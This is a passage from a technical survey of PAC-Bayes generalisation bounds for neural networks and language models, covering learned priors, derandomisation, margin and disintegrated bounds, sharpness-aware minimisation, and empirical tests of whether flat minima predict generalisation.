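The prior network never saw the second part of the data, so one could test it there and apply Hoeffding's inequality, with no posterior or KL divergence. If the PAC-Bayes bound is no tighter than the resulting bound, its tightness comes from the held-out data and not from any property of learning.

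Lotfi and colleagues made this comparison and found that the plain Hoeffding bound for a prior network matched or beat the earlier data-dependent PAC-Bayes bounds on CIFAR-10. In their own experiments the KL divergence was at or near zero across different splits, so the second stage of training added almost nothing. The results of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues allow another test, because they include the test errors of both the prior network and the final randomised predictor. In the table, the percentage after each network is the share of the training data used for the prior.

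| Network and training objective | Test error, prior network | Test error, final predictor | KL divergence / n | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers, 50%, quadratic | 1.04% | 1.04% | 0.0001 | 1.55% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, 70%, classic | 14.90% | 14.75% | 0.0003 | 16.67% |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers, 50%, classic | 25.18% | 25.37% | 0.0035 | 29.01% |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers, 50%, lambda | 25.18% | 23.07% | 0.0611 | 37.30% |

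In the first two rows, the posterior has barely moved from the prior. For the 15-layer network, which has about 13 million parameters, the KL divergence is 0.0003 × 15,000, or about 4.5. The final predictor got 15.48% of the 15,000 remaining images wrong. A single network fixed in advance with that error rate would have a held-out bound of 16.3% at the same confidence, slightly better than the 16.67% from PAC-Bayes.

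In the last row, the posterior learned from the remaining data and cut the test error by two percentage points, but the KL divergence rose and the bound worsened to 37.3%. Testing the prior network on the 25,000 remaining images, without further training, would have given an error bound of about 26%. The objection therefore holds for the tightest bounds. When the bound is close to the real error, nearly all the learning took place while training the prior, on data the bound doesn't use. García-Pérez and colleagues leave learned priors out of their experiments for this reason.

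Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues point out that the final predictor learns from every example, whereas a held-out test set cannot be used for training. This is an advantage when labels are scarce, but the table shows that on these datasets the extra learning either helped little or made the guarantee worse.

Dziugaite and colleagues concede that holding out a small test set gives the tightest guarantee. They want to find out why a network generalises, which a test score does not explain. When the prior is learned from part of the data, the KL divergence measures how far the weights that ordinary training finds with all the data are from those it finds with that part. Their 11% bound on MNIST reflects a divergence that is not negligible, and is not just a restated test result, since a held-out test of such a network would give an error of 1% or 2%.

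However, Lotfi and colleagues observe that a bound with a learned prior does not constrain how the prior network came to generalise. If 70% of the data was used to train the prior, the bound accounts at most for what was learned from the other 30%. They therefore regard the looser data-free bounds as more informative about learning, and the tighter data-dependent ones as certificates.

### Language models

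Language models make the bounded-loss problem harder, because the usual loss is cross-entropy over a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. In 2024 Sanae Lotfi and others computed compression bounds for language-model pretraining, smoothing the predictions to limit the loss. In 2025 Marc Finzi and others published a bound that accounts for the variance of the loss, so the loss's range matters less.

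*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures a model's complexity by its number of active features, on the order of ten thousand, instead of its billions of weights. It reports cross-entropy in bits per token.

| Model | Samples in the bound | Training loss | Bound | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 200,000 | 7.37 | 14.84 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 Small | 32,000 | 7.37 | 20.11 | 15.62 |
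| Gemma-2B | 200,000 | 6.43 | 13.60 | 17.97 |
| Gemma-2B | 32,000 | 6.44 | 15.42 | 17.97 |

The best of these bounds is still about twice the measured loss, and the GPT-2 bound with 200,000 samples is less than one bit better than guessing. If those samples were independent and new to the model, testing on them directly would give a much tighter bound, with a margin of about 0.05 bits for a loss capped at 20 bits. As with the image classifiers, such a bound is interesting for the property it relies on, not for its numerical value.

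PAC-Bayes bounds can also use distributions over prompts instead of weights. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) bounds the performance of a fixed language model with a prompt chosen from data. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and prompts of 50 tokens, a uniform prior gives a KL divergence of 541 for any single prompt. McAllester's margin is then about 1.6 with 100 examples, and reducing it to 0.2 takes nearly 7,000 examples. For small samples, the paper uses a more informative prior that favours some prompts over others before the search begins.

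The tightest results for a language model are for fine-tuning with a naturally bounded loss. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) fine-tune Qwen3.5-4B, a pretrained model with about four billion parameters, on tasks where a program can check the answer. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average reward is the accuracy, and no clipping or smoothing is needed to bound the loss.

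The difficulty is that the model's answers are random, and their probabilities depend on the weights. Zhu and colleagues use a standard trick to separate the two. At each step, add a random number from a fixed distribution (the Gumbel distribution) to the score of every token, then choose the token with the highest total. This gives each token exactly the probability it would have under ordinary sampling. The answer is now a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the weights, and neither the prompts nor the noise depend on the weights. The usual argument then applies. With m prompts, k sampled answers to each and a fine-tuning update that takes b bits to describe, the population accuracy falls below the measured accuracy by at most

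(1 + 1/√k) · √( (b ln 2 + 2 ln b + ln(2/δ)) / (2m) ).

To keep b small, the method first trains a large update without restrictions, then trains a much smaller one to imitate it. The small update combines fixed random matrices using a few trainable numbers, each rounded to one of five values. The bound depends only on the small update, so training the large one does not loosen it. The small update kept 84% to 97% of the large one's accuracy, and training it without the imitation step lowered the guaranteed accuracy by 15% on average.

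The tests covered mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, with between 439,000 and 2.5 million prompts each. The guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the measured accuracy of the compressed model, and 9 to 51 points above that of the model before fine-tuning. For three of the four tasks, the compression term lowers the guarantee by 7 to 8 points. With about 450,000 prompts, that corresponds to an update of roughly 7,000 bits, less than a kilobyte. Measuring accuracy on a random subset of 4,096 training prompts, to save computing time, lowers the guarantee by another 2.2 points.

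These guarantees cover the fine-tuning but not the pretraining, just as Lotfi and colleagues' transfer bounds do not cover the network they start from. They also require that the base model had not learned from the training prompts, which is hard to verify because much of the material comes from public collections of mathematics problems and examination questions. The update may be small partly because the base model had already learned from the problems used to compute the bound.

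## Does the bound cover the trained network or only a noisy copy of it?

PAC-Bayes bounds limit the average risk of networks drawn from Q, but people usually train one network and use it without noise. In Dziugaite and Roy's experiments, the noise-free networks made about half as many test errors as the noisy ones, but this does not follow from their bound. Researchers call the step from the noisy predictor to a single network derandomisation.

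### How far apart the two risks can be

Suppose the correct answer is always B and a model has one weight w. If w is irrational, the model always answers B. Each rational number encodes a finite list of inputs, and a model with that weight answers B for the inputs on its list and A for all others. A learner receives 10,000 examples and picks a rational w between −1 and 1 that encodes exactly those inputs. This model makes no training errors but is wrong on every input outside the training set.

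Let P be a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let Q be the same Gaussian centred on w. The KL divergence between them is at most 0.5. A weight drawn from Q is irrational with probability 1, so the noisy predictor is always right, and for δ = 0.05 the inverted Langford–Seeger bound limits its risk to 0.09%. The bound holds for the noisy predictor, but the trained model's risk is close to 100%.

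Real networks are less extreme, because their scores change continuously with their weights. But the predicted class still changes abruptly where the top two scores tie, so a proof for the noise-free network needs an extra assumption or gives a looser bound.

### Taking a vote

In general, the majority vote of the networks in Q, weighted by their probabilities, has at most twice the risk of the noisy predictor, because whenever the vote is wrong on an example, at least half of the networks by weight are wrong too. For linear classifiers, Langford and Shawe-Taylor showed that the vote is the same as the original classifier. The noise they use is as likely to raise a score as to lower it, so the majority always matches the noise-free prediction.

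This works well when the margin is large, meaning that the training examples lie well on the correct side of the decision boundary. Suppose the weight vector and the inputs have length at most 1 and every training example has a margin of at least 0.25. For δ = 0.05 and 200 examples, Langford and Shawe-Taylor's approximate formula bounds the noisy classifier's risk by 0.42, whatever the number of weights. Doubling this bound gives 0.84 for the original classifier, which falls below 0.5 with about 350 examples.

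In a neural network, the vote and the noise-free network can disagree, as in the example above. The factor of 2 also applies to the training error, so if the noisy predictor gets 10% of the training data wrong, the bound on its vote's error is at least 20%. Leblanc and Germain (2025), in *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization*, give bounds for single classifiers, including majority votes, that are up to twice as tight as popular alternatives, though the classifiers are sometimes less accurate.

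### Margins

For a network with several classes, the margin on an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. Let r_γ(w) be the share of training examples with a margin of γ or less. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, consider noise that, with probability at least 1/2, moves every output by less than γ/4 on every possible input. They prove that the noise-free network then satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

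R(w) ≤ r_γ(w) + 4 √( ( KL(Q||P) + ln(6n/δ) ) / (n − 1) ),

where R(w) is its error rate on new data. The proof has four steps:

1. Discard every noise draw that moves some output by γ/4 or more. At least half of Q's probability remains, and rescaling it gives a new posterior.
2. Under the new posterior, the difference between two scores moves by less than γ/2. If the noise-free network makes an error, every remaining noisy network therefore has a margin below γ/2 on that example. Conversely, a noisy network can have a margin of γ/2 or less only where the noise-free margin is below γ.
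3. Apply a PAC-Bayes bound to the new posterior, counting margins of γ/2 or less as errors. This loss is 0 or 1, so it is bounded.
4. Discarding up to half of Q raises the KL divergence to at most 2(KL(Q||P) + 1).

The margin error r_γ(w) replaces the average sharpness in the bound. This change loosens the bound mainly by doubling the KL divergence, since most of the constant 4 comes from an older version of the PAC-Bayes bound. With modern constants, 50,000 examples and a KL divergence of 5,000, the doubling raises the square-root term from 0.224 to 0.316.

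The hard part is finding how much noise a network tolerates. Neyshabur and colleagues use the spectral norm of each layer's weight matrix, which is the most the matrix can stretch a vector. Noise in one layer changes that layer's output, and each later layer can magnify the change by at most its own spectral norm. ReLU units never magnify a difference. So for inputs of length at most B and noise matrices Uᵢ that are small compared with the weight matrices Wᵢ, the outputs move by at most

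e · B · (‖W₁‖ × … × ‖W_L‖) · ( ‖U₁‖/‖W₁‖ + … + ‖U_L‖/‖W_L‖ ),

where L is the number of layers and e is about 2.72. Choosing the largest noise that keeps this below γ/4 gives a bound in terms of the weights alone. Apart from logarithms and constants, its square-root term is

(B L / γ) · (‖W₁‖ × … × ‖W_L‖) · √( k · (f₁/‖W₁‖² + … + f_L/‖W_L‖²) / n ),

where k is the number of units per layer and fᵢ is the sum of the squared weights in layer i.

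The proof allows only very small noise. Suppose a network has three layers of 1,000 units, each layer has a spectral norm of 2 and squared weights that sum to 1,000, and γ equals B. The noise level σ can then be only about 0.00002, or about 1/1,500 of a typical weight. With a prior centred at zero, the KL divergence is about 3.6 trillion. Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge that Dziugaite and Roy's numerical bounds are much tighter. Their own bound can be tighter than a parameter-counting bound only if the weight matrices have some structure, such as many similar units.

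Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, attribute part of this looseness to giving every weight the same noise, and part to using the spectral norm to measure how noise spreads. They vary the noise across directions in weight space according to how strongly each direction affects the outputs. Their bounds are comparable to the earlier ones or tighter.

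### Noise that is harmless for most inputs

The condition above is stricter than necessary, because a single noise draw must leave the outputs stable on every possible input. Suppose that each draw disturbs a different 1% of inputs. No draw then meets the condition, although 99% of the draws leave any given input undisturbed. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Deterministic PAC-Bayesian generalization bounds for deep networks via generalizing noise-resilience*, only require that for most inputs, at most a fraction 1/√n of the draws disturb the output. With n = 10,000 examples, that fraction is 1%.

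One can check on the training data that noise is harmless, but the proof also needs this for new data, and assuming it would be circular. Nagarajan and Kolter therefore prove that stability to noise generalises. They list properties that make a ReLU network stable on a given input, for example that the outputs of each layer are not too large and that no unit is close to its switching point. They then carry these properties over to new data one at a time, starting from the lowest layers. Once the earlier properties hold on most new inputs, noise barely affects the next one, so a PAC-Bayes bound can limit how often it fails. The loss is again bounded, because a property either holds or fails on each input.

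The resulting square-root term is, up to logarithms,

L · ‖w − w₀‖ / (σ\*√n),

where w₀ is the random starting point and σ\* is the largest noise that the listed properties can tolerate. The factor L appears because the number of properties grows with depth.

The new bound avoids the product of spectral norms, but σ\* shrinks in proportion to the smallest distance between any unit and its switching point on any training input. In practice a few units are always very close. On MNIST networks with 40 units per layer, the other quantities in 1/σ\* grew with depth like 1.57^L, while the spectral-norm product grew like 2.15^L. Over 28 layers, this amounts to a factor of about 6,600, and at that depth the new bound was better than the older ones. For shallower networks it was orders of magnitude worse.

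Excluding the 5% of training images whose units were closest to switching makes the bound invalid, and even then 1/σ\* contained a term of about 10,000. With eight layers and 60,000 examples, the bound would then be about 2,000 times the distance that training moved the weights.

### Drawing one network and keeping it

Another option is to add the noise once and use the resulting network for every prediction. Bounds for a single draw go back to Catoni and to Gilles Blanchard and François Fleuret in 2007, according to *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026). Theorists call them disintegrated bounds. With probability at least 1 − δ over both the sample and the draw of h from Q,

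kl( r(h), R(h) ) ≤ ( ln( Q(h)/P(h) ) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n.

The proof is shorter than McAllester's. Multiplying exp(n · kl(r(h), R(h))) by P(h)/Q(h) turns an average over Q into an average over P, so the average of the product over samples and draws is at most 2√n. Applying Markov's inequality and taking a logarithm completes the proof.

The bound uses the log ratio for the drawn network in place of the KL divergence, which is the average of that log ratio over draws from Q. For two Gaussians with the same noise level, the log ratio has a standard deviation of √(2 KL(Q||P)). With a KL divergence of 5,000 this is 100, or 2% of the divergence, so the bound barely changes from one draw to the next. During training, though, a single step may change the KL divergence by much less than 100, so the random variation can hide the improvement.

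Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021), in *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds*, replace the log ratio with the Rényi divergence, which depends on Q and P as a whole and so does not vary between draws. For order 2, it is the logarithm of the average of (Q(h)/P(h))² under the prior P. They put the extra term for covering a single draw at ln(8/δ²)/n, about 0.002 for 5,000 examples and δ = 0.05. But the Rényi divergence is larger than the KL divergence, and for the two Gaussians it is exactly twice as large. A KL divergence of 5,000 with 50,000 examples therefore gives a margin of 0.316, the same as the modern version of the margin argument.

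Unlike McAllester's theorem, neither kind of single-draw bound holds for every posterior at once. The user must fix the rule that turns data into Q before seeing the data, and comparing several rules requires a union bound. Both kinds of bound apply to a network with noise in its weights, not to the trained network at the centre of Q.

### One draw from the Gibbs posterior

If the learning method itself produces a random network, the draw is the trained network and there is nothing to derandomise. Andreas Maurer applies the single-draw bound in this way to the Gibbs posterior in *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures*. For this posterior, the log ratio is −λr(h) − ln Z. Let v be the prior probability of all models whose training loss is at most r(h) + s. The lower limit on Z from the discussion of the Gibbs posterior then gives, for a loss between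 0 and 1,

kl( r(h), R(h) ) ≤ ( λs + ln(1/v) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n

for every s at once. The prior volume v that narrows the gap is the total over the whole weight space, so a network in a narrow minimum benefits from wide minima elsewhere, although the Gibbs posterior rarely draws from narrow ones.

Maurer also answers the objection that rescaling a ReLU network's layers changes how flat a minimum looks. He argues that the prior must be rescaled in the same way, which leaves the volumes unchanged.

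Setting s = 1 makes v equal to 1 and gives a bound of about λ/n whatever the data. That bound is useless when λ exceeds n, although networks often generalise in that range. With 10,000 examples and λ = 100,000, setting s = 0.001 gives a bound of about 2% for a network with no training errors, provided that v is at least e^(−100), or about 4 × 10^(−44). The bound can therefore be small even when good networks are extremely rare under the prior. But nobody could estimate so small a probability by drawing networks from the prior, and Maurer concludes that the bound seems incomputable. Common training methods also only approximate draws from a Gibbs posterior.

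### Using the smoothness of the loss

If the loss is a convex function of the weights, Jensen's inequality shows that adding zero-mean noise to the weights cannot lower the population risk on average, so the bound for the noisy predictor also applies to the noise-free model. This covers linear models with a convex loss, but not neural networks.

*Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* replaces convexity with an exact identity. Besides the average sharpness on the training data, r(Q) − r(w), there is an average sharpness on new data, R(Q) − R(w). Adding and subtracting these terms gives

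R(w) = r(w) + [ R(Q) − r(Q) ] + [ training sharpness − sharpness on new data ].

A PAC-Bayes bound limits the first bracket. The second is exactly what removing the noise adds, and it matters only if the loss around w is flatter on new data than on the training data. We therefore need to know whether sharpness generalises from the training data to new data. Because the learner chooses w after seeing the data, any guarantee must hold for all weight vectors up to some length at once. The paper obtains this guarantee from the Rademacher complexity of the sharpness, which is small if the loss and the network's outputs are smooth functions.

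The bound then adds terms that shrink like 1/√n and grow with the noise level, the allowed length of the weight vector, and the first and second derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights. Less noise reduces these terms but increases the KL divergence. The loss in this bound can be the one that gradient descent minimises, unlike the margin error, which changes in jumps.

The loss can be unbounded, provided there is a limit on how fast it and its slope change with the outputs. For unbounded losses, the bound still contains the average over the prior that appears when each model has its own loss range. As with linear models, this average is finite for small enough λ if the network's hidden units have bounded outputs, because the scores then grow only linearly with the last layer's weights. The theorem does not directly apply to ReLU networks, because their outputs have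 kinks.

### Assuming that noise does no good

The simplest solution is to assume that random noise does not lower the population risk, so that R(w) ≤ R(Q). *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020) makes this assumption. The paper introduced SAM, a widely used training method that aims to minimise the highest training loss within a distance ρ of the current weights, rather than the loss at those weights. Each update takes one step of length ρ in the direction of the gradient, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This doubles the number of gradient computations. On ImageNet, SAM cut the error rate of a ResNet-152 trained for 200 passes through the data from 20.3% to 18.5%.

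Foret and colleagues motivate SAM with a theorem. For a network with d weights and the assumption above, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(w) ≤ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of r(w + ε) + √( ( d · ln( 1 + a‖w‖²/ρ² ) + 4 ln(n/δ) + … ) / (n − 1) ),

where a = (1 + √(ln n/d))² is close to 1 for large networks and the dots stand for smaller logarithmic terms. The proof starts from average sharpness and ends with worst-case sharpness:

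1. Apply a PAC-Bayes bound to Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ around w, choosing the prior's variance from a list fixed in advance.
2. In high dimensions, the length of the noise vector is almost constant, close to σ√d. It exceeds σ(√d + √(ln n)) with probability at most 1/√n. Set ρ equal to this length.
3. When the noise stays within distance ρ, the training loss is at most the maximum over the ball. Otherwise it is at most 1, which adds no more than 1/√n to the average.
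4. Use the assumption to replace R(Q) with R(w).

The first and third steps need a loss of at most 1, but the paper requires only a non-negative loss. *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) states the upper limit of 1 in a related theorem and keeps the assumption about noise.

Foret and colleagues expect the assumption to hold for the final trained network, but note that it "does not necessarily hold for any w". For small noise, R(Q) − R(w) is about σ²/2 times the trace of the Hessian of the population risk, so the assumption fails where that risk curves downwards on average. Checking it requires new labelled data, which could instead be used to test the network directly. The theorem as printed makes the assumption for noise of standard deviation ρ per weight, but the proof uses a standard deviation smaller by a factor of about √d.

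The bound also depends on the number of weights again. For the network with 1,649,402 parameters and 50,000 examples, the square-root term falls below 1 only if ρ is more than about 5.7 times the length of the weight vector. A ball that large contains the all-zero network, which does no better than guessing, so the bound is vacuous for every ρ.

### Does the theorem explain why SAM works?

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022) argue in *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* that the theorem does not explain why SAM works. The PAC-Bayes part of the proof concerns random noise, and replacing the average over the noise with the maximum only makes the bound looser. If the theorem explained SAM, training with random noise should also reduce test error, and so should a version of SAM that finds the worst direction for the whole training set. In their experiments with ResNets on CIFAR-10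 and CIFAR-100, neither reduced test error much. Test error improved substantially only when SAM found a separate worst direction for each batch of 128 examples.

The theorem can be extended to maxima taken separately for each batch, but these are on average at least as large as a single maximum taken over all the data. The only method that works therefore has the loosest of the three bounds.

SAM also does not find the maximum in the theorem. *Stabilizing Sharpness-aware Minimization Through A Simple Renormalization Strategy* (2024) calls the PAC-Bayes account fundamentally limited because SAM takes only one approximate step uphill. In Foret and colleagues' experiments, the approximation made little difference to accuracy. Taking five steps instead of one raised the estimated sharpness of a network on CIFAR-10 from 0.17 to 2.26, but its test error stayed at 2.77%.

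Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest instead that SAM steers training towards particular solutions among the many that fit the data. They prove this for diagonal linear networks, a simplified model, where SAM reaches solutions that generalise better than those of ordinary gradient descent. They also found that a flatter minimum can generalise worse. SAM with batches of 1,024 images reached a flatter minimum than ordinary training with batches of 128, measured by worst-case sharpness averaged over small batches. Its test error was nevertheless higher, at 6.80% against 6.17% on CIFAR-10 and 28.31% against 25.06% on CIFAR-100.

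## Does average sharpness predict which networks generalise?

The claim that flat minima generalise well can mean three things: that a network with low average sharpness and small weights is guaranteed a small generalisation gap, that the flatter of the networks people train tend to have smaller gaps, or that making a network flatter would shrink its gap. PAC-Bayes bounds support only the guarantee, and only for the noisy predictor. Testing the correlation and the causal claim takes experiments, and the results depend on how one measures sharpness.

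### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues pointed out in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) that many different weight settings make a ReLU network compute the same function. Doubling all the weights into a ReLU unit doubles its output, and halving the weights out of it undoes the change. More generally, multiplying one layer's weights by a > 0 and dividing the next layer's by a leaves every prediction, and therefore the population risk, unchanged.

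The loss surface around the weights does change. The loss at (w₁, w₂) equals the loss at (a·w₁, w₂/a), and differentiating this identity twice shows what happens to the Hessian. The block of second derivatives for the first layer is divided by a², the block for the second layer is multiplied by a², and the mixed block stays the same. If the two layers' blocks have traces T₁ and T₂, the new trace is

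T₁/a² + a²T₂.

Two networks that compute the same function can have very different average sharpness. One example is a network with two weights that outputs w₂ · max(w₁x, 0) and has a single training example, with x = 1 and correct output 1. For positive w₁ the squared error is (w₁w₂ − 1)², which is zero whenever w₁w₂ = 1. At those points the network always computes max(x, 0), but the trace of the Hessian is 2(w₁² + w₂²), which is 4 for the weights (1, 1) and about 200 for (10, 0.1). With noise of standard deviation 0.1 on each weight, the average sharpness is 0.02 for (1, 1) and 1.0 for (10, 0.1).

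Other definitions of sharpness have the same problem. For worst-case sharpness, some choice of a gives the first layer's weight vector length ρ, so the ball of radius ρ around the rescaled weights contains a network whose first layer is all zeros. That network gives the same output for every input, so the highest loss in the ball is at least that of the best constant prediction. Measuring flatness by the volume of the connected region with nearly constant loss makes every minimum infinitely flat. In the example, the loss is below 0.01 between the curves w₁w₂ = 0.9 and w₁w₂ = 1.1, and this strip has infinite area.

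So a sharp minimum can generalise as well as a flat one. The objection is weaker against the idea that flat minima generalise well, because rescaling cannot reduce the trace below 2√(T₁T₂), which is 4 in the example. *Minimum sharpness* (2021) uses the lowest trace that rescaling can reach as its measure of sharpness. For D layers whose Hessian blocks have traces T₁ to T_D, this is D · (T₁ × … × T_D)^(1/D).

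The lower limit on sharpness disappears under other parametrisations of the same network. Weight normalisation, a common technique, writes each weight vector as a length s times a direction v/‖v‖. Scaling v then leaves the function unchanged but, as Dinh and colleagues show, can make the minimum as flat or as sharp as one likes in the directions of v.

### Counting the norm as well

Neyshabur and colleagues had a partial answer in 2017, when they argued that sharpness is informative only in combination with the norm of the weights. Let N₁ and N₂ be the squared lengths of the two layers' weight vectors. Rescaling changes the squared norm to a²N₁ + N₂/a². With the best noise level, the bound depends on the squared norm times the trace, which becomes

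N₁T₁ + N₂T₂ + a⁴N₁T₂ + N₂T₁/a⁴.

This product is 8 for the weights (1, 1) and about 20,000 for (10, 0.1), although both networks compute the same function. The square-root form of the bound grows with the cube root of the product, so it is nearly 14 times larger for the second network. Including the norm therefore does not make the measure invariant to rescaling the weights.

The bound is valid for both sets of weights, though much looser for one of them, and no rescaling can push the product below (√(N₁T₁) + √(N₂T₂))². Since the theorem holds for every posterior at once, one can also choose the rescaling that gives the tightest bound. The guarantee then applies to a noisy copy of the rescaled network.

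Lintilhac and Shaikh remark that simple rescalings that reduce either the sharpness or the norm often increase the other. With two layers, this happens only when a⁴ is between T₁/T₂, where the trace is smallest, and N₂/N₁, where the norm is smallest. Outside that range, the trace and the norm rise or fall together. In the example the two values are equal, so any departure from (1, 1) raises both the trace and the norm.

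### Scaling the noise to the weights

The remaining dependence on a comes from giving every weight the same noise. If each layer has its own noise level, rescaled along with its weights, the noisy network computes the same random function as before, so its average sharpness is unchanged. The KL divergence is also unchanged if the prior is rescaled in the same way. Dinh and colleagues suspect that the paradox arises because the Bayesian arguments for flat minima rely on the KL divergence, which does not depend on the choice of coordinates, whereas flatness does.

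A valid bound can use a different noise level for each layer if the prior's levels come from lists fixed in advance. By the earlier calculation, this adds roughly 10 per layer to the KL divergence, which is negligible when the total is in the thousands.

One can go further and scale the noise to each individual weight. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, describe two proposals of this kind. Tsuzuku and colleagues suggested a rescaled sharpness based on PAC-Bayes theory in 2020 and reported a high correlation with generalisation for ResNets on CIFAR-10. In 2021 Kwon and colleagues introduced adaptive sharpness, in which weight wᵢ gets noise of standard deviation ρ|wᵢ|. For small ρ, its average version is

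(ρ²/2) · (the sum over all weights of wᵢ²Hᵢᵢ),

where Hᵢᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of the Hessian. In the example this sum is 4 for every pair of weights with w₁w₂ = 1. The same invariance holds for networks with batch normalisation, which standardises the signals inside a network, and approximately for transformers.

However, adaptive sharpness does not lead to a useful bound. If the prior had the same noise levels as the posterior, each weight would add wᵢ²/(2ρ²wᵢ²) = 1/(2ρ²) to the KL divergence, whatever its size. At ρ = 0.5, a network with 1,649,402 weights would have a KL divergence of 3.3 million, so with 50,000 examples McAllester's margin would be about 5.7. The resulting bound would also be invalid, because the prior's noise levels would depend on the trained weights. The KL divergence would be the same for every network with a given architecture, so it could not help to rank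 them.

Like the ordinary trace, adaptive sharpness shrinks towards zero if training keeps scaling up the scores of a classifier that already fits its data. To prevent this, Tsuzuku and colleagues proposed dividing each example's scores by their standard deviation across classes.

### Two newer invariant measures

Ahmed and colleagues aim for a sharpness measure that no smooth change of coordinates can affect. They use the trace of G⁻¹H, where H is the Hessian and G is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the model's predicted probabilities respond to changes in the weights. A change of coordinates transforms G and H in the same way, so its effect cancels. This requires G to have an inverse, but in a ReLU network changing the rescaling factor a does not affect the predictions, so G is zero in that direction and has no inverse. Dinh and colleagues had already noted that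 the rescaling symmetry makes this kind of metric singular.

In their experiments, Ahmed and colleagues use only the diagonal of G and add a small constant to each entry. They acknowledge that this version is only approximately invariant, but report that it tracks generalisation where the ordinary trace does not. They tested one small network on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, with a few batch sizes and learning rates.

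Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, argue that the unevenness of the Hessian's eigenvalues matters more than their size. They take the Hessian of one layer, divide its eigenvalues by their sum so that they form a probability distribution p, and define

Rényi sharpness = −(1/(1 − α)) · ln(the sum of pᵢ^α),

where α is a positive number other than 1. A layer with a hundred equal eigenvalues has a Rényi sharpness of −4.6, and one with a single non-zero eigenvalue has 0. Rescaling a layer multiplies all its eigenvalues by the same factor, which the division removes.

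The division also removes the overall size of the eigenvalues, which average sharpness measures. A layer whose eigenvalues are all 100 has the same Rényi sharpness as one whose eigenvalues are all 0.01, though the same noise raises the loss 10,000 times as much in the first. Zhang, Sun and Liu report a strong and consistent correlation between Rényi sharpness and generalisation, and they prove two PAC-Bayes-style bounds that contain this sharpness. The bound for a single trained network adds half the Rényi sharpness to the numerator under the square root. For a million weights this term lies between −6.9 and 0. With 50,000 examples it changes the quantity under the root by at most 0.00007, so the bound cannot explain a strong correlation.

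### Tests on thousands of networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues ran the first large test of the correlation in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They trained more than 10,000 small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They varied seven settings, with three values each, and stopped training when the cross-entropy reached 0.01, so that differences in training loss would not reveal which networks generalised better. They then compared over 40 measures with the measured generalisation gaps.

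Their score is a rank correlation, the share of pairs of networks that a measure orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly. To stop one influential setting from dominating, they calculated it among networks that differed in only one setting, then averaged over all seven settings. A measure based only on network depth would score 0.362 without this step and 0.11 with it.

Two of the measures combine sharpness with the norm of the weights. Each divides the norm by the size of the largest disturbance of the weights that keeps training error at 10% or below. One uses random noise, as in the PAC-Bayes bound, and the other uses the worst direction. A third measure leaves out the norm and scales the worst-case disturbance to the size of each weight.

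| Setting varied | Random noise and norm | Worst direction and norm | Worst direction, scaled to each weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.705 | 0.716 | 0.762 |
| Weight decay | 0.564 | 0.591 | 0.741 |
| Depth | 0.546 | 0.816 | 0.824 |
| Batch size | 0.526 | 0.542 | 0.570 |
| Optimiser | 0.341 | 0.297 | 0.297 |
| Dropout | −0.076 | −0.359 | 0.148 |
| Width | −0.086 | 0.185 | 0.269 |
| Average | 0.360 | 0.398 | 0.516 |

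Averages of 0.360 and 0.516, among the best in the study, mean that about 68% and 76% of pairs were in the right order. For comparison, a measure that gave each network's true gap to within a random error of about 2 percentage points would score 0.487. Measures based on the VC dimension and on spectral norms had negative scores. But the version closest to the PAC-Bayes bound was no better than chance for width and dropout, and the failure on width matches a 2017 finding by Neyshabur and colleagues. Removing the norm from the measures made little difference, which casts doubt on the norm's role in ranking networks.

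Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to the averaging, arguing that a theory of generalisation should hold in every setting within its scope, so its worst result matters more than its average. They compared 24 measures on about 1.6 million pairs of networks trained on the same two datasets, discarding pairs whose difference in generalisation gap was within the noise. For each measure, they found at least one change of setting where it always predicted the wrong direction of change in the gap.

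The detailed results are more encouraging. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data. When depth changed, most measures failed in most cases, but a few PAC-Bayes measures did better, and one of them had almost all its failures on CIFAR-10. Width was hard to test because only 328 of 4,000 comparisons between widths showed a difference in generalisation gap larger than the noise.

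Andriushchenko and colleagues tested larger models and made the task easier in one respect, by comparing only networks with the same architecture and training examples. They checked whether sharpness correlated strongly with generalisation across all the models, or at least whether the flattest models generalised well. For 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, the correlation between worst-case adaptive sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative, with or without normalised outputs. They also fine-tuned pretrained image and language models. Overall, sharpness correlated more strongly with training settings such as the learning rate than with generalisation. Sharper models often did better on test data from a different source than the training data.

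These results are strong evidence against using adaptive sharpness alone to choose between modern models. They are weaker evidence about the PAC-Bayes bound's combination of average sharpness and the norm, because the main comparisons used worst-case sharpness and none of the measures included the norm.

### Keeping sharpness and complexity apart

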